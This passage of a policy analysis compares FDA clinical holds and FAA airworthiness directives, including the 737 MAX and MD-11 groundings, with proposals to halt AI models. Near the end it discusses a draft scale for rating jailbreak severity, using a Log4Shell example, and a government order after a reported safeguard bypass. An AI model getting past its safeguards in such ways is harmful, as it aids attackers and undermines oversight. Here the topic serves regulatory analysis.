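| FDA, on a new application | 30 days from receipt | The trial may begin |
| FDA, explaining a hold in writing | 30 days from the hold | The hold continues |
| FDA, on a complete response | 30 days from receipt | The hold continues |
| Sponsor, on a proposal to make its application inactive | 30 days from notice | The FDA may make it inactive |
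| Sponsor, on a proposal to terminate its application | 30 days from notice | The FDA terminates it |

The default at expiry, meaning what happens when a time limit runs out without a decision, therefore changes once a hold is in place. If the FDA does not respond in time, a new trial can start, but a held trial stays stopped. This makes sense as a safety rule, because a missed deadline does not correct a danger that officials have already identified. But a sponsor has no automatic remedy if the FDA leaves its answer unread.

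If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year or more, the FDA may place the application on inactive status. The sponsor can revive it by submitting a new plan and waiting another 30 days. After five years of inactivity, the FDA may propose to terminate the application. Termination would require the sponsor to end its trials and recall or otherwise dispose of unused supplies.

Sponsors have stronger rights against termination than against a hold. Before terminating an application, the FDA must normally propose the termination and give the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem or explain it. If the FDA rejects the sponsor's answer, it must offer a hearing. In an emergency, the director of the drug or biologics centre can terminate an application immediately, but the sponsor then gets a hearing on whether to reinstate it. The regulation gives no right to a hearing on a hold,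 even one that has lasted long enough to have much the same effect as a termination.

### A hold on a gene therapy in 2025

Rocket Pharmaceuticals was testing a gene therapy called RP-A501 for Danon disease, a rare inherited condition that damages the heart. In May 2025 a patient in its Phase 2 trial developed capillary leak syndrome, in which fluid escapes from small blood vessels, and later died after an infection. Rocket stopped dosing patients, and the FDA imposed a hold on 23 May. Rocket announced the hold on 27 May, after a holiday weekend, and its shares lost more than half their value that day.

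Rocket had recently added an immune-suppressing drug to the regimen patients received before the therapy, so the investigation had to consider that drug as well as the therapy. The company proposed dropping the added drug, lowering the dose of the therapy, and treating the next three patients at least four weeks apart. On 20 August, Rocket announced that the FDA had lifted the hold, 89 days after imposing it.

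When the trial resumed, each change to its conditions addressed a possible cause of the death or limited the harm if the cause was something else. But a sponsor doesn't always have to change the treatment, because the regulation also allows a trial to resume if the sponsor "otherwise satisfies the agency", which it can do with better evidence. In October 2026 the FDA lifted its hold on Aardvark Therapeutics' drug ARD-101 after cardiac safety studies found no events at therapeutic doses, according to The Biotech Times' *Aardvark Therapeutics wins FDA lift of ARD-101 clinical hold* (2026).

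### Appeals within the FDA and in court

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. If the complaint is about procedure, such as an unanswered letter, the sponsor starts with the staff member assigned to its application and can then go to the agency's ombudsman. For a scientific dispute, it starts with the reviewers. The sponsor can request a meeting with them and their managers, bring its own consultants and suggest outside experts, although the FDA decides whether to invite any. The agency may also refer a major scientific question to one of its standing advisory committees.

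If the division won't lift the hold, the sponsor can appeal to the office above it, then to the head of the Office of New Drugs and finally to the director of the drug centre. These officials all work for the FDA, which aims to answer each appeal within 30 days. They consider the evidence that the division had, so a sponsor with new data has to take it to the division first. The hold stays in force during appeals, so a sponsor that can fix the problem will usually get its trial running sooner by submitting a complete response than by appealing.

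Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can set aside a hold that is arbitrary, exceeds the FDA's legal powers or breaks the agency's own rules. But judges rarely substitute their scientific judgment for the FDA's, and a sponsor that wins may get only a new decision from the same agency.

Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued the FDA in 2019 over a partial hold that barred it from giving patients its drug tradipitant for more than 12 weeks before completing a nine-month toxicity study in non-rodent animals. Vanda argued that the study was scientifically unnecessary and objected to killing dogs for it. A federal judge in Washington upheld the hold in January 2020, almost a year after Vanda sued. Many held trials resume sooner than that, so a lawsuit is mainly useful when the two sides disagree on a lasting question of principle. A sponsor that sues will also need the same FDA division's cooperation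 later.

### How common holds are

The FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications in fiscal year 2013 and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. Manufacturing and product quality were the most common reasons, followed by clinical problems and then animal toxicology. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

The rate was similar for cancer drugs. *Is FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer* (2024) cites an FDA analysis of 956 cancer products whose sponsors applied between 2014 and 2017. The agency put 75 of them on hold, about 8%. Two-thirds of these holds came before a Phase 1 trial began, usually because of questions about safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising it, or who could take part.

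Applications for some kinds of product are put on hold or withdrawn more often. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found that, of 739 applications for plant-based drugs that the FDA received through 2020, about a quarter were initially put on hold or withdrawn. That figure includes withdrawals, so the rate of holds alone must be lower.

According to a Wall Street Journal count that the 2024 article on cancer trials also cites, FDA holds rose from an average of 557 a year between 2011 and 2016 to 664 a year over the next five years, and then to 747 in 2022. These totals are much higher than the 125 in the 2013 figures, probably because they include holds on trials already under way and on products that the drug centre doesn't review.

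Most of the growth seems to come from an increase in trials. Between 2014 and 2021, holds rose by 66% and applications by 43%, so holds per application rose by only about 16% (1.66 divided by 1.43). The trend also varied by product type. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reported that drug holds had reached a 12-year high while holds on gene and cell therapies were falling.

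The typical length of a hold is harder to determine. Rocket waited about three months, while Pink Sheet reported that bluebird bio's gene therapy for sickle-cell disease spent a year on hold. Some sponsors give up, and a trial may never resume because the drug is bad, the sponsor is short of money or reviewers demanded something unreasonable.

### Who finds out

The FDA normally keeps trial applications confidential. Under section 312.130 of the regulations, it won't disclose that an application exists unless that is already public. An application can reveal how a company makes a drug and which diseases it is pursuing, so competitors would benefit from seeing it.

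The public therefore usually learns of a hold from the sponsor. Listed companies often announce holds because the news can move their share price, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors. *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven's epilepsy drug* (Alvarado, 2026) reported on 10 September 2026 that a hold affected a study some analysts considered necessary for the drug's approval. Biohaven had sold its rights to the drug weeks earlier. Anyone who buys the rights to a drug or a company's shares has good reason to want to know when the FDA first raised a concern, but the FDA's confidentiality rules largely leave it to the sponsor to tell them.

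Patients in a trial may learn of a hold from their doctors, who have to stop or change treatment. A patient can also ask the FDA for any safety report about their own use of the drug. People considering joining a trial may see only a "suspended" status and a short reason on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov.

Recent FDA measures have made this system a little more open. In August 2026 the agency signed an agreement that lets it share non-public information about the companies it oversees with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, which can use it to check company filings and investigate misleading statements. *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026) adds that the FDA now encourages sponsors to announce their trial applications when they file them. According to the agency, companies or third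 parties already disclose about 96% of filings for novel drugs and biologics. If that is right, the secrecy rule hides the existence of very few applications, and protecting their details is a better reason for confidentiality.

### Publishing rejection letters

The FDA has gone further with its decisions on whether a drug may be sold. When it refuses to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which is unrelated to a sponsor's complete response to a hold.

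The FDA used to treat rejection letters as confidential, and companies described them selectively. In 2015 its researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons the agency had given, about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. Company announcements of holds also warrant caution, since companies have a similar incentive to leave out the most damaging details.

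On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said drug developers had been "playing a guessing game" with the agency (Tobacco Reporter, *FDA Embraces “Radical Transparency” by Publishing CRLs*). That September the FDA released 89 more and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them.

The policy has been unstable since then. In April 2026 the agency paused prompt publication after the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for an unnamed drug manufacturer, filed a petition asking that companies get notice before publication so they could contest what the FDA blacked out. The FDA formally confirmed the pause in July, then resumed publishing days later. On 2 October it again defended disclosure in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026), arguing that companies' omissions could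 mislead patients and investors. Six weeks later, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that publication seemed to have stopped again.

Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that the policy of publishing letters for unapproved drugs violates the FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to RAPS's *Expert*. The agency has planned a new rule to enable publication, which would give the policy a firmer legal basis. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier commissioner who supported the idea but did not carry it out, said the obstacle had been the staff time needed to remove confidential material, not industry objections.

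Even so, analysts cited in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* said companies had become more forthcoming about rejections because readers could compare their statements with the FDA's published letters. Readers can't make that comparison for most holds, since the publication policy doesn't cover hold letters.

Consumer advocates want the FDA to open more of its work to the public. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026) made 32 recommendations and concluded that none definitely required a new statute, although 16 would benefit from one. RAPS's *Advocacy group calls for greater transparency at FDA* quotes CSPI's complaint that drug review is less open than food additive review, where the agency discloses petitions within 30 days of filing. But Congress required that openness by statute, and drug applications may contain more valuable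 secrets than food additive petitions.

### Complaints about delay and inconsistency

A hold can take a long time to clear even when everyone meets the deadlines. The FDA can take up to 30 days to explain the hold and another 30 to review the sponsor's response. Before responding, the sponsor may have to run a new animal study or change how it makes the drug. If the response is inadequate, the sponsor has to respond again and wait up to another 30 days.

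Staff shortages may be making holds more likely. Charlie Paterson of PA Consulting told Studna's publication that reduced FDA capacity and staff turnover in 2025 had created uncertainty, leading to "more conservative holds before studies even begin". The 30-day default could contribute, because a reviewer who is running out of time has to let the trial start or find a reason to stop it, and insufficient information is an easy reason to give. But Paterson's remark is one consultant's impression, and there are no hold figures for 2025 or 2026 to test it against.

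The FDA's main answer to complaints about delay has been to speed up the start of trials. In September 2026 it launched a pilot programme that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to bring medicines into human testing sooner, according to Wu's *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026). The agency has also asked Congress for a faster alternative to the usual trial application that would rely less on animal toxicology, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s budget proposal include policy wish list* (2026). These changes could prevent some holds but would do little for a sponsor whose trial is already on hold.

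When the FDA wrote hold procedures into its regulations in 1987, several commenters welcomed the change, but others objected to the proposed criteria and procedures, according to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. FDA divisions can differ in how they apply a phrase like "unreasonable and significant risk". Some variation is appropriate, because a drug for a fatal cancer may justify risks that a headache pill doesn't. In the 2013 figures, hold rates were similar for companies and academic researchers, and for rare and common diseases. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show whether two divisions would have treated the same application alike.

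The FDA set up a committee in 1991 to monitor how it used holds. By 2008 it was running internal meetings where reviewers from across the drug centre could discuss difficult cases. An FDA procedure (2008) replaced random selection of cases with suggestions from the review divisions, including cases where they had considered a hold but not imposed one. Discussing these last cases is a good way to learn what reviewers think justifies a hold. But random selection is better for detecting inconsistency, because a division that chooses its own cases can leave out the decisions it would find hardest to defend.

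## Airworthiness directives: how aviation regulators restrict or ground aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes its restrictions on aircraft and its reasons for them, whereas the FDA keeps most clinical holds confidential. The FAA's main tool is the airworthiness directive, a legally binding rule that requires owners and operators to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. Most directives require an inspection, a repair or a change to a manual while the aircraft stays in service. A few ground each aircraft of a type until its operator has done the required work.

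### The two-part test

Under eCFR's *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA can issue a directive only if it finds that a product has an unsafe condition and that other products sharing its type design probably have the same problem or will develop it. A type design is the approved design to which a manufacturer builds every aircraft of a model. The second finding limits directives to problems that a fleet may share. For example, every owner needs to act if the design makes a bolt likely to crack, but if a mechanic fits the wrong bolt to one aircraft, the FAA can deal with that aircraft and that mechanic.

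Part 39 doesn't define an unsafe condition or set a level of risk at which one exists, and the FAA doesn't have to know why a part failed before it acts. This gives officials a lot of discretion. They can ground a fleet the day after an accident or let it fly for months with a known fault while the manufacturer works on a repair.

Whoever operates the aircraft must comply with the directive, and each flight that breaks it is a separate violation. An owner who has already modified the affected part must still comply or get the FAA to approve an alternative.

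### Proposals, immediate rules and emergency directives

The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive, invites comments, considers them and then issues a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days after publication. This process suits problems that develop slowly. In November 2026, the FAA proposed that operators of Falcon 7X and 8X business jets adopt revised maintenance limits within 90 days. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Proposes Tighter Falcon 7X Airworthiness Limits for 161 US Jets*, reported that the public had until 21 December to comment.

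When the danger is more pressing, the FAA can issue a binding rule first and take comments afterwards. The Administrative Procedure Act allows this if the agency has good cause to find that prior comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The FAA did this in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Helicopters* (2026) after a report of a gap in the assemblies that help hold a helicopter's main gearbox in place. The agency may amend the rule in response to comments, but operators have to obey it in the meantime.

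In the most urgent cases, the FAA sends all known US owners and operators an emergency directive, which binds them on receipt. The agency later publishes the same requirements in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to bind anyone it missed. For example, it sent a directive to helicopter owners on 12 January 2026 and published it on 2 February.

An emergency directive can ground aircraft for only a short time. On 28 November 2025, the European Union's aviation regulator issued one for the Airbus A320 family, after a JetBlue flight unexpectedly pitched down a month earlier. It affected about 6,000 aircraft worldwide, but most needed only an earlier version of their flight control software, and airlines finished nearly all the work within days.

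### What a directive contains

Directives follow a standard layout, so an operator can quickly find out whether one applies and what to do. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), which grounded some 737-9s after a panel blew out in flight, is a short example:

- **Affected products:** Boeing 737-9s with a mid-cabin door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit.
- **Unsafe condition:** a plug could come off in flight, injuring people, striking the aircraft or causing a loss of control.
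- **Required action:** inspect the aircraft and make any necessary repairs, using a method that a named FAA office has approved.
- **Compliance time:** before any further flight.
- **Final fix:** none yet. The FAA called the directive an "interim action" and left open whether it would make another rule.

The notice also gives the number of US aircraft affected, the estimated cost, and the name and telephone number of an FAA manager. Other directives set the compliance time in days, flight hours or flights. Some require repeated inspections until the operator makes a permanent repair, which the FAA calls terminating action.

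A directive stays in force until the FAA replaces or removes it, but an operator that completes the required work can usually fly again without waiting for the rest of the fleet.

### Alternative methods of compliance

Under section 39.19, anyone may propose an alternative method of compliance with a directive, or a different deadline, if the proposal provides "an acceptable level of safety". An operator normally sends its proposal to its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees that operator. The inspector may add comments and then sends the proposal to the manager of the office named in the directive. The operator can't use the alternative until that manager approves it, and Part 39 sets no deadline for an answer.

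The procedure lets an operator challenge the remedy without proving that the aircraft was already safe. It also lets the FAA accept a better repair without rewriting the directive. The responsible office can tell other operators about alternatives it has approved.

In the door plug directive, the FAA also let a unit inside Boeing approve alternative repairs. The people in this unit are Boeing employees, but the FAA authorises them to make certain findings on its behalf. The arrangement saves time and uses the engineers who know the aircraft best, but it also lets Boeing's employees approve departures from a rule about Boeing's own aircraft.

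The FAA can permit a special flight so that an operator can move a grounded aircraft for repair. It allowed only unpressurised flights for the 737-9s because cabin pressure could force out a loose plug.

### Emergency orders

The FAA can also ground aircraft with an emergency order, under a different legal power. Federal law lets the administrator issue immediately effective orders when an air safety emergency requires them. The agency used this power to ground the 737 MAX in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019).

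A directive has to identify an unsafe condition and the action that will address it. The 737 MAX order prohibited flight without identifying either. It cited similarities between two crashes that justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause", and the prohibition applied while that investigation continued. The order covered US airlines everywhere and foreign airlines in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate, and small businesses and most individuals faced fines of up to $13,333 per flight.

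Like a directive, the order had no end date. It would last until the administrator decided that the emergency no longer required it. Such an order is useful when officials have good reason to suspect a common fault but don't yet know how to correct it. However, operators can't end the restriction by making a repair.

### Review in the courts

Anyone with a substantial interest in an airworthiness directive or an emergency order can ask a federal appeals court to review it, either in Washington, DC, or in the circuit where they live or have their main place of business. They must file within 60 days.

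Challenging an airworthiness directive in court doesn't suspend it. The court may put the directive on hold while it considers the case, but only after giving the FAA notice and finding good cause. Judges must accept the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so a challenger needs more than an expert who disagrees. In 2018 the appeals court in Washington upheld a directive requiring owners to remove certain replacement engine cylinders, about a year and a half after the FAA issued it. An operator can also petition the FAA to amend or repeal a directive, but the directive stays in force in the meantime. Operators with grounded aircraft will therefore usually get them flying sooner by complying or proposing another way to comply than by suing.

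### The 737 MAX, 2018 to 2020

The FAA has used these powers in three major groundings since 2019.

| Aircraft | Legal instrument | Time from accident to grounding | Aircraft covered | Time until the FAA approved a way to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Emergency order, 13 March 2019 | 135 days after the first crash, 3 days after the second | 371 worldwide; 72 on the US register in 2020 | 20 months |
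| Boeing 737-9 with door plugs | Emergency directive, 6 January 2024 | 1 day | 171 worldwide, including 144 on the US register | 18 days |
| MD-11, then MD-10 and DC-10 | Emergency directives, 8 and 14 November 2025 | 4 days for the MD-11 | 167 on the US register | About six months for the MD-11 |

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, which repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that pushes the nose down. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that a false sensor reading could force the aircraft into a dive, according to AIN (2019). But the directive only changed the flight manual's instructions on how pilots should respond. The fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

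That December, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a permanent fix. Officials judged that the new instructions made the risk acceptable until the software was ready. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The public learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing a year after it was made.

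China grounded the 737 MAX the next day. Dozens of other countries' regulators and airlines followed while the FAA was still reaffirming that the aircraft was safe, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, when it received new evidence from the wreckage and better satellite tracking of the flight. The same day, Boeing recommended grounding the worldwide fleet, which it put at 371 aircraft in a statement quoted in FreightWaves' *U.S. airlines, Boeing ground all 737 MAX aircraft after FAA reversal*.

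Two crashes of a new model in under five months were already strong evidence, and other regulators found them sufficient to ground the MAX. The FAA could reasonably say it had waited for evidence, and a regulator that grounded a fleet after every crash would ground many safe aircraft. No MAX crashed during the extra days the FAA waited. The FAA did more harm in November, when it relied on pilots to cope with a design fault.

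### Published conditions for the MAX's return

The FAA published a proposed directive in August 2020 and received about 230 submissions. It also tested the new procedures with regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union, using airline pilots with different levels of experience. The final rule, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), took effect on 20 November. Operators of existing US aircraft had to:

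- install flight control software that uses both of the relevant sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time
- install display software that warns pilots of a disagreement between the sensors
- add new and revised emergency checklists to the flight manual
- separate wires that control the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail
- test the sensors and complete a readiness flight.

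The new software also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so pilots can keep control with the control column alone. Separate rules required new pilot training.

According to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020), the FAA ended the emergency order for the existing US fleet when it published the new directive in its place. Those aircraft therefore went directly from a general ban to a list of required repairs.

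The public comments changed some details, including two emergency checklists, but not the basic design. About thirty submissions concerned whether two sensors were enough, and many of these commenters wanted a third. The FAA replied that the aircraft could fly and land safely without MCAS, so MCAS didn't need to keep working after a sensor failed. Other commenters wanted the MAX grounded permanently, but the FAA said it had no factual basis for that once the required changes had corrected the unsafe condition.

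Victims' families and others also asked for the data behind these conclusions. The FAA published a summary of nearly 100 pages but withheld Boeing's detailed safety analyses as trade secrets. It argued that manufacturers would share less if they expected publication. The passenger group Flyers Rights sued for the documents and lost on appeal in 2023. The FAA's argument has some merit, and commenters raised serious technical objections even without the analyses. But they couldn't check the calculations, and errors in Boeing's earlier analysis had helped cause the crisis.

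A Technical Advisory Board partly filled this gap. Its members included FAA specialists who hadn't worked on the original certification, along with experts from the US Air Force, NASA and the Volpe transportation research centre. The board reviewed the redesign of MCAS, and the FAA and Boeing had to resolve any problems it considered essential to fix before the aircraft could return to service.

### What investigators found and what changed

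An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing and the FAA had not assessed MCAS as a complete system. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff, and its officials didn't fully understand how MCAS had changed during development. In September 2020 the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, the company's concealment of information and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS and agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge.

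Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems that can act without a pilot's command. The Act gives the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf and prohibits managers from interfering with those employees' work. The Act kept delegation, probably because the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to do all this work itself.

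In 2019, the FAA also took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual new MAX aircraft. It returned part of this work to Boeing in September 2025 and the rest on 20 July 2026. According to the FAA (2026), its own inspectors and Boeing's had found comparable production quality while issuing certificates in alternating weeks.

### The 737-9 door plug, January 2024

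A door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 on 5 January 2024, shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The FAA issued its emergency directive the next day. FlightGlobal reported that it covered 171 of the 215 737-9s worldwide, and that Alaska and United had already grounded aircraft themselves.

Alaska Airlines initially returned 18 of its 65 aircraft to service because mechanics had examined their door plugs during recent heavy maintenance, according to a company statement in Flightradar24's *737-9 MAX grounding timeline* (2024). The airline withdrew them when it became unclear whether those checks satisfied the directive, which required an FAA-approved method. The FAA had not yet approved one.

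Boeing submitted inspection instructions on 8 January, but the FAA sent them back for revision. The agency approved a final procedure on 24 January, and airlines began flying the aircraft again within days. The FAA had estimated that inspecting each aircraft would take up to eight hours and cost up to $680, so most of the delay came from working out what to inspect and how.

The older 737-900ER has an identical plug, but the FAA only encouraged airlines to inspect it, in a safety alert issued after some had found problems with bolts. ch-aviation's *FAA recommends B737-900ER door plug checks* noted that these checks were not mandatory and that the aircraft stayed in service. The alert's title and wording made clear that it was a request without legal force.

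The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't ground aircraft, found that Boeing had delivered the Alaska aircraft without the four bolts that hold the plug in place. The FAA could use its directive to make airlines find missing bolts, but not to correct the factory practices that had left them out, so it separately limited how many 737s Boeing could build each month.

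### The MD-11, November 2025

UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo aircraft, lost its left engine during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The FAA grounded the MD-11 four days later, after UPS and FedEx had stopped flying theirs on Boeing's recommendation. On 14 November it extended the grounding to the MD-10 and DC-10, which have similar engine mounts. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the FAA put the number of affected US aircraft at 167 and acknowledged that the cause was still under investigation.

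The FAA acted quickly after the crash, but the warning signs went back more than two decades. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) describes evidence from an NTSB hearing about a bearing in the engine mount. Boeing, which had bought the MD-11's maker in 1997, first heard of a broken bearing in 2002. In 2007 a maintenance company found another, along with a crack in one of the two lugs that help attach the engine to the wing. Boeing concluded that the second lug would hold if the first broke, and told the FAA that the bearing was "not a safety issue", but both lugs broke in the crash.

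Boeing wrote to operators in 2008 and 2011 recommending a redesigned bearing. In the 2011 letter, Boeing mentioned four earlier failures but said they would not endanger a flight, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. Such letters are only advice, as Insurance Journal (2026) explains, and UPS decided it didn't need to do anything more. An FAA adviser said at the hearing that the crack in the lug was not included in the formal safety review, and that the decision might have been different if it had been.

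The FAA also relied on Boeing's analysis when it let operators postpone a more thorough inspection of the lugs. After Boeing applied in 2014, the agency raised the limit for that inspection from 19,900 flights to 29,260. The aircraft that crashed had made about 21,000 flights, so under the original limit the inspection would have come due before the accident, though it might not have found the damage.

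Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year and classes roughly half as potential safety issues, of which 50 to 100 lead to directives. With so many reports, the FAA has to rely on Boeing to identify many of the serious cases, and it may never see evidence that Boeing leaves out. Boeing misjudged the MD-11's bearing long before the 2020 reforms, so the crash doesn't show that those reforms failed. Under the current process, repeated bearing failures would produce several separate cases, which could prompt the FAA to investigate on its own initiative.

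In April 2026 Rep. McGarvey's office published a congressional letter urging the FAA to ground the MD-11 permanently. The agency instead approved Boeing's plan for returning it to service in May, with new bearings and more frequent inspections. FedEx resumed flights that month after a grounding it had said could cost up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. UPS had already retired its 26 MD-11s after finding broken bearings on three of them.

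The conditions for returning the MD-11 to service were harder for the public to examine than those for the 737 MAX. The November directive required an FAA-approved method but did not describe one. Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reported that Boeing sent the approved inspection instructions directly to operators, and that the FAA referred further questions to Boeing and the airlines.

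## How far the medical and aviation comparisons apply to AI models

Clinical holds and airworthiness directives let officials stop a dangerous product and give its maker a way to start again. The argument for copying them has three premises:

1. Releasing an AI model can cause severe harm.
2. Regulators in other industries stop harmful products through bounded procedures, with stated grounds, a responsible official and conditions for resuming.
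3. The features that make those procedures work are also present in AI.

If all three premises are true, governments should be able to halt AI models in a similar way. Anthropic and the Trump administration both accept the first premise for the strongest models. The second is broadly true, although holds and directives have no end date, so their grounds and conditions are the main limits on them. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

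A missing feature doesn't always defeat the argument, because some features could be added. Congress could pass a statute, and developers and officials could agree on a scale of harm. But no law can make a model's weights impossible to copy.

### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

Most people who compare AI with drugs or aircraft want a regulator to approve models before release. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules modelled on the FAA's, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests. Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) reports that AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system in October.

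Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They defined it as required experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They doubted that a simple version would suit frontier AI, because it is hard to say exactly what the regulated product is, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, risks may spread from one system to others, and many parties share the work of building and deploying a model. They thought that better testing and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems.

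*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) is more favourable, but sets out steps for governments to take before applying approval regulation to frontier models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes certifying models as the FAA certifies aircraft designs, involving regulators at each stage of development as the FDA does, and requiring built-in accident prevention as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for reactors.

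In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) opposes mandatory vetting, expecting it to add little security while harming innovation and competition. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) also opposes an approval agency, which he thinks would punish companies that politicians dislike. But he thinks the current approach may be worse. The FDA must decide on technical grounds under a law that limits its powers, whereas outsiders don't know what made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell or what later made it safe enough.

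Some of this criticism doesn't apply to clinical holds. The FDA lets a drug trial begin after 30 days unless it objects, so a government could similarly have the power to hold models without having to approve every one. That would reduce the burden Lyons fears, but it wouldn't remove the danger of political retaliation, because an official can single out a company with a hold just as easily as by refusing a licence.

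The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might instead agree on a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body would still need legal power to stop a model and a way to judge how dangerous the model was.

### A legal mandate and a measure of harm

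The FDA and the FAA act under statutes that define what they may stop and why. The United States has no such statute for AI models, which is why the Commerce Department resorted to export law in June. Mark and Scher expect courts to require new legislation before an agency can approve or block models, because under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. They also warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI, though the FAA's power to issue a binding rule first and take comments later suggests a faster alternative.

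Anthropic's legislative proposal (2026) includes several options for a government power to delay or pause a model. In one, an agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing risk report or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The European Union already has such a power for general-purpose models, so a legal mandate is possible.

An agreed measure of harm will be harder to create. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI rules with aviation's certification standards, which limit the failure probability of a function such as flight control to one in a billion per hour of operation. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. AI regulation has no comparable figure. But this difference matters more for certifying aircraft than for grounding them, because the FAA doesn't need a number to issue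 a directive. Meeting a reliability target also doesn't prove that an aircraft is safe, since software can work as specified and still be dangerous, as the 737 MAX's MCAS software did.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that test scores can't do for AI what crash tests do for cars until researchers understand much better how models work internally. The drug comparison weakens this argument, since doctors use some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) accepts that evaluators can establish whether an AI system works without knowing how. But it notes that a drug has a stable chemical composition, while an AI system changes with its updates and its setting. A test result may therefore go out of date soon after officials rely on it. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), people also disagree more about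 what to test in AI than about clinical endpoints, the outcomes that drug trials measure.

The FDA already regulates medical devices that use AI, and can recall them. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), most of these devices are narrow systems with fixed algorithms that reviewers can examine. The agency had not authorised any generative AI device by April 2026, and it may not yet have the tools to evaluate one. Its success with existing AI devices is weak evidence that the same methods would work for a general-purpose model.

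For cyber misuse, a shared measure may be closer. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for the severity of jailbreaks and is working on it with other companies. Severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack requires and how easily others can obtain the technique. Officials would want their own say in the scoring because the scale might restrain the company drafting it.

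In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw. It would score zero today, even though the model's behaviour is the same, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Officials therefore can't judge how severe a jailbreak is by examining one developer's model alone. A cracked engine mount, by contrast, is just as dangerous whether or not other aircraft have cracks too.

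### Evidence, defects and fixes

At the time of the June order, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the bypass and had to work out which report the government was relying on. But the evidence was fairly easy to share, and over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. A lab and the government can also give a hosted model the same prompts and see how it responds, which is an advantage over aviation, where investigators can't repeat a crash.

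It also matters who runs the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the 737 MAX to argue that manufacturers have a dangerous conflict of interest when they certify their own products, and that AI auditors should be independent. The same objection applies to Anthropic's own comparison of Fable 5 with other models.

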